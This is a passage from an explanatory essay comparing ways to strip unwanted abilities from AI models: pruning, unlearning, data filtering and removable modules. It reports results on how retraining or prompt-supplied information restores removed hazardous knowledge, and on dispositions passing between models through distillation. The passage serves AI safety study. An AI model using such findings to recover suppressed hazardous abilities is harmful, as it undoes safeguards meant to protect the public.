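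loss on the wanted task + *λ* Σ (length of each neuron's weights)

where a neuron's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose two neurons have two weights each. If the weights are (3, 0) and (4, 0), the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. If they are (3, 4) and (0, 0), it is only 5, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. The same numbers cost less when they sit in one neuron, and the developer can then delete the other neuron without any loss. Weights that serve only the unwanted task add to the penalty and do nothing for the wanted one, so training shrinks them. After 10,000 steps of this, Michaud and colleagues could prune the network more heavily, and they couldn't bring back the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

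They then compared the methods on more realistic tasks. For recognising handwritten even digits, they required 97 per cent accuracy and counted the neurons and training examples each method needed. Pruning a general digit recogniser did better than distilling it or training a new network. With fewer than 25 hidden neurons, only pruning reached 97 per cent consistently.

For language models, the narrow task was to predict the next token in Python files. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, to several sizes and retrained it on Python. They compared the results with new models that learned Python from scratch or from the probabilities of a larger Llama model. For a given size and amount of Python text, the pruned models predicted best. The sparsity penalty was less useful here because deleting neurons and retraining without it was more efficient. The comparison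 doesn't count the training of the general model, so it applies best to a firm that can download one for free.

It also made little difference which neurons they deleted. After moderate retraining, models that had lost neurons at random did about as well as those that had lost the neurons with the lowest scores. This suggests that the model had no distinct group of Python neurons, or at least none that the scores could identify. Armstrong and colleagues did find neurons selective for code in other models, but they did not retrain the models after damaging them.

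A smaller model isn't necessarily narrower. Michaud and colleagues tested their pruned language models only on Python, so the models may have kept much of their knowledge of other subjects, such as recipes and Roman history. The researchers also used a simple pruning method and didn't tune the settings for each model, so better methods might separate skills more cleanly.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether a strong specialist can always be extracted from a general model. The answer may depend on what makes the model general. If it has many circuits for separate tasks, a developer could in principle copy the ones for tax and leave the rest. If it relies mostly on a single algorithm in every subject, a good tax adviser would need that algorithm and so would keep much of the generality. Fodor's contrast between vertical and horizontal faculties raises the same issue.

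Neither pruning nor distillation clearly removes shared dispositions. A pruned scheduler starts with the general model's own weights, and a distilled one learns from a teacher's probabilities. In the experiments on subliminal learning, training on those probabilities was enough to pass a preference for bears between different models.

### Removing a subject after training

Unlearning changes a finished model's weights so that the model performs badly on a chosen subject. The most direct way is to run training in reverse, with each step making text on that subject less likely. Another is to scramble the model's internal activity when it processes such text. Both take little compute compared with training a new model. But the model uses the same weights for other subjects, so its general ability tends to decline, and it may regain what it unlearned.

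Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, tried to limit the damage to general ability. They paired each hazardous prompt with a harmless one that was otherwise alike. They then swapped the model's internal activity between the two to find which parts mattered most for the hazardous subject. They changed only those parts, as far as possible in directions that weren't used for general ability.

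The researchers tested three small open models on four-option questions about hazardous subjects, on which guessing would score 25 per cent. One model, Qwen3-8B, scored 62.1 per cent before treatment. Their method reduced this to 38.9 per cent and kept 95.8 per cent of the model's general performance. Reverse training on the whole model gave a similar score, 39.8 per cent, but kept only 87.4 per cent of general performance.

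The subject was only partly separable from everything else. In Qwen3-8B, a fifth of the parts that Das and Roy examined accounted for about 58 per cent of the measured effect. Changing 1 per cent of the weights lowered the score to 41.2 per cent and kept 96.1 per cent of general performance. Changing 5 per cent lowered the score by only another 2.4 points, while general performance fell to 91.8 per cent.

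Das and Roy then compared how quickly the ability returned after each method. They started with models that all scored about 40 per cent, and either pushed the model's internal activity towards the forgotten subject or briefly retrained the model on it. The ability returned after every method, though more slowly after their own, and even then enough retraining restored a good part of it. Two models with the same exam score can therefore differ in how much they have really lost.

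### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Data filtering keeps a subject out of the training data, so that it doesn't have to be removed from the model later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to keep knowledge related to biological threats out of models with 6.9 billion weights. They searched every document for suspicious terms and used a small classifier to decide whether to discard those with two or more. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded all such documents. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training and did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

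The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, with 300 million tokens of text. Models with safeguards added after training could withstand less than a tenth as much. This resistance is much better evidence of a missing ability than a low exam score is.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. A scheduler trained without tax documents might likewise answer a tax question if the patient pasted in the official guidance. In Fodor's terms, filtering removes information from the database but does little to narrow the range of inputs the system can analyse. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood retraining combined with information supplied in the prompt.

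A filter can also remove too much. An article about cookery may contain one sentence about food poisoning, and removing the whole article loses the cookery too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, to try to produce models that were capable in biology but not medicine. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but it didn't learn to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaced them. Small scraps of text can matter: an older model learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

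They measured the effect by estimating how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, token filtering reduced this to about one seven-thousandth of the computing power used to train the filtered model, while discarding whole documents reduced it to only about one thirtieth. After token filtering, the model scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The effect grew with model size and was ten times as robust to retraining as that of a leading unlearning method.

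The filtered models were also easier than unfiltered ones to train to refuse medical questions, so a model can lack knowledge of a subject and still recognize and decline questions about it.

### A filtered model in use

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot applied filtering to a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It planned to publish the model's weights, which a developer can't recall once people have downloaded them. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material included and 33.3 per cent for the previous model, Kimi K3.

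The model therefore gained 47.7 points over its predecessor even with the filtering, about a sixth less than the 57.2 points gained without it.

This is far from the near-chance scores that Rathi and Radford obtained in medicine, and the way Moonshot trained the model suggests two reasons. First, Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes it as a further-trained version of K3, so the company filtered the later training of a model that could already exploit a third of the flaws. Second, the skill came partly from ordinary programming. Moonshot hadn't set out to teach hacking, but the ability rose as the model trained on broad coding data and practised security tasks. The company removed the security material but kept the general coding tasks. Finding a flaw to exploit it is much the same work as finding one to fix it, so a model that remains an excellent programmer is likely to remain a fairly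 good hacker. A model that gives tax advice presents a similar problem, because it can't work out a deduction without arithmetic.

### Putting a subject in a removable part

Filtering produces one model with one set of gaps. A firm that wanted one model with tax law, another with medicine and a third with neither would have to pay for three training runs. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get all the versions from a single run by giving each special subject its own part of the network.

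Each layer has a large core and several small modules, one for each special subject. Its output is

*h*ₒᵤₜ = core(*h*) + *m*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + …

where *h* is the input to the layer, *E*₁ and *E*₂ are modules, and each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, for instance, the virology module is on and always learns from the text, while the core learns from it only part of the time. The other modules are off and don't change. After training, the developer switches off the modules for subjects that a given customer shouldn't have.

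Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on general text and text in four special subjects, which were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching modules off gave nearly the same results as training a separate filtered model for each combination of subjects, and used a fifth of the training compute. The missing subjects were also about as hard to restore as in the filtered models, though the test allowed only about half a million tokens of retraining. Roland and colleagues expect that much more retraining would restore some of the missing knowledge even in filtered models. The results held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

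LoRA adapters did nearly as well when the base model had been trained only on general text and each adapter was then trained on one specialized subject, though the modules worked better when several were on at once. Removing such an adapter removes the model's knowledge of that subject. Removing the tax adviser's adapter wouldn't do this if its base model had already been trained on text about tax, as nearly any general model has.

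Modules had a larger advantage over filtering when the data were badly labelled. Roland and colleagues left half the training text unlabelled, so a filter would miss much of what it should remove. They measured how well the models had learned the unwanted subjects, on a scale where 1 is the level an ordinary model reaches with all its training. The filtered models reached 0.85 and the modular ones 0.60. A likely reason is that once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text.

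Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to do the same with models that other developers had already trained. They added eight new experts to each layer of mixture-of-experts models, copying the existing experts that were more active on hazardous text than on general text. They then trained the models further, updating only the new experts on hazardous text and turning them off for general text. The hazardous knowledge in the old experts faded because nothing in their training reinforced it. Finally, they removed the new experts and applied a light form of unlearning to what remained.

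In one Qwen model, removing the experts lowered the score on a test of hazardous biology from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Putting them back raised it to 80.8, so the knowledge was in those experts. With the experts removed, further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions raised the score only to 42.8 per cent. The same training raised the score from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent after the best unlearning method had been used instead.

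That comparison favours the removable experts, because Jin and colleagues left them attached during the further training and then removed them. The experts could therefore absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise have gone into the rest of the model. A developer can train a model this way before releasing it, but someone else who retrains the released version won't have those experts, so the result is a poor guide to how well the removal would withstand such retraining. The result also varied between models, and in one from the Intern family the score rose from 29.6 to 55.0 per cent.

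Removing hazardous biology did the most damage to performance in neighbouring subjects. Biology and health made up 15 per cent of the questions on a general exam but 57 to 75 per cent of the marks lost after the removal. A firm that removed tax law from its scheduler in this way could expect more damage to the scheduler's knowledge of accountancy than to its knowledge of French.

Each expert can also learn from its own dataset. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a model of this kind, in which the owner of a dataset can withdraw it by removing the expert trained on it. Without the news expert, the model got worse at writing news. But the model also often used a shared public expert, whatever the subject, so removing one expert does not leave the model without general abilities.

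### What a narrow scheduler would cost

The methods differ most in when a developer has to decide which abilities the model should lack. The table compares their cost, how much general ability they leave, and how well the excluded abilities stay absent.

| Method | Cost | General ability that remains | Resistance to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on narrow data | A new model for each service, which can be small | Only what the data teach | Best, since nothing is hidden |
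| Distillation | A general teacher and a new small model | Untested outside the domain | Untested |
| Pruning | Low, if a general model is available | Untested outside the domain in language models | Poor in parity networks without the sparsity penalty, good with it |
| Unlearning | Low | About 95 per cent with Das and Roy's method | Poor; the ability returned under every method |
| Data filtering | Under 1 per cent extra, but a new training run for each set of gaps | Nearly all | Good, unless the prompt supplies the information |
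| Modules built in during training | One run for many combinations | Nearly all | About as good as filtering |
| Experts added after training | Further training of an existing model | Most, with losses in neighbouring subjects | Good in some models, moderate in others |

Modules would come closest to giving the firm two services that differ in fact. The firm could switch on a tax module for the adviser and leave it off for the scheduler, which would then know much less about tax under any prompt. Both services would still share the core, including its language, arithmetic and probably its dispositions. The model's developer would also have to plan for modules before training the base model, and a firm that rents its model from another company usually has no say in that.

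Filters and modules also require a list of what to leave out. The list is manageable when a developer is worried about a few dangerous subjects, but for a scheduler it would have to include nearly everything people write about. Roland and colleagues tried up to 20 removable subjects, all of them topics of children's stories, and the separation weakened slightly as the number grew. A calendar, a few menus and some fixed rules would be cheaper than any of these methods for a clinic that needs a scheduler with no other abilities.
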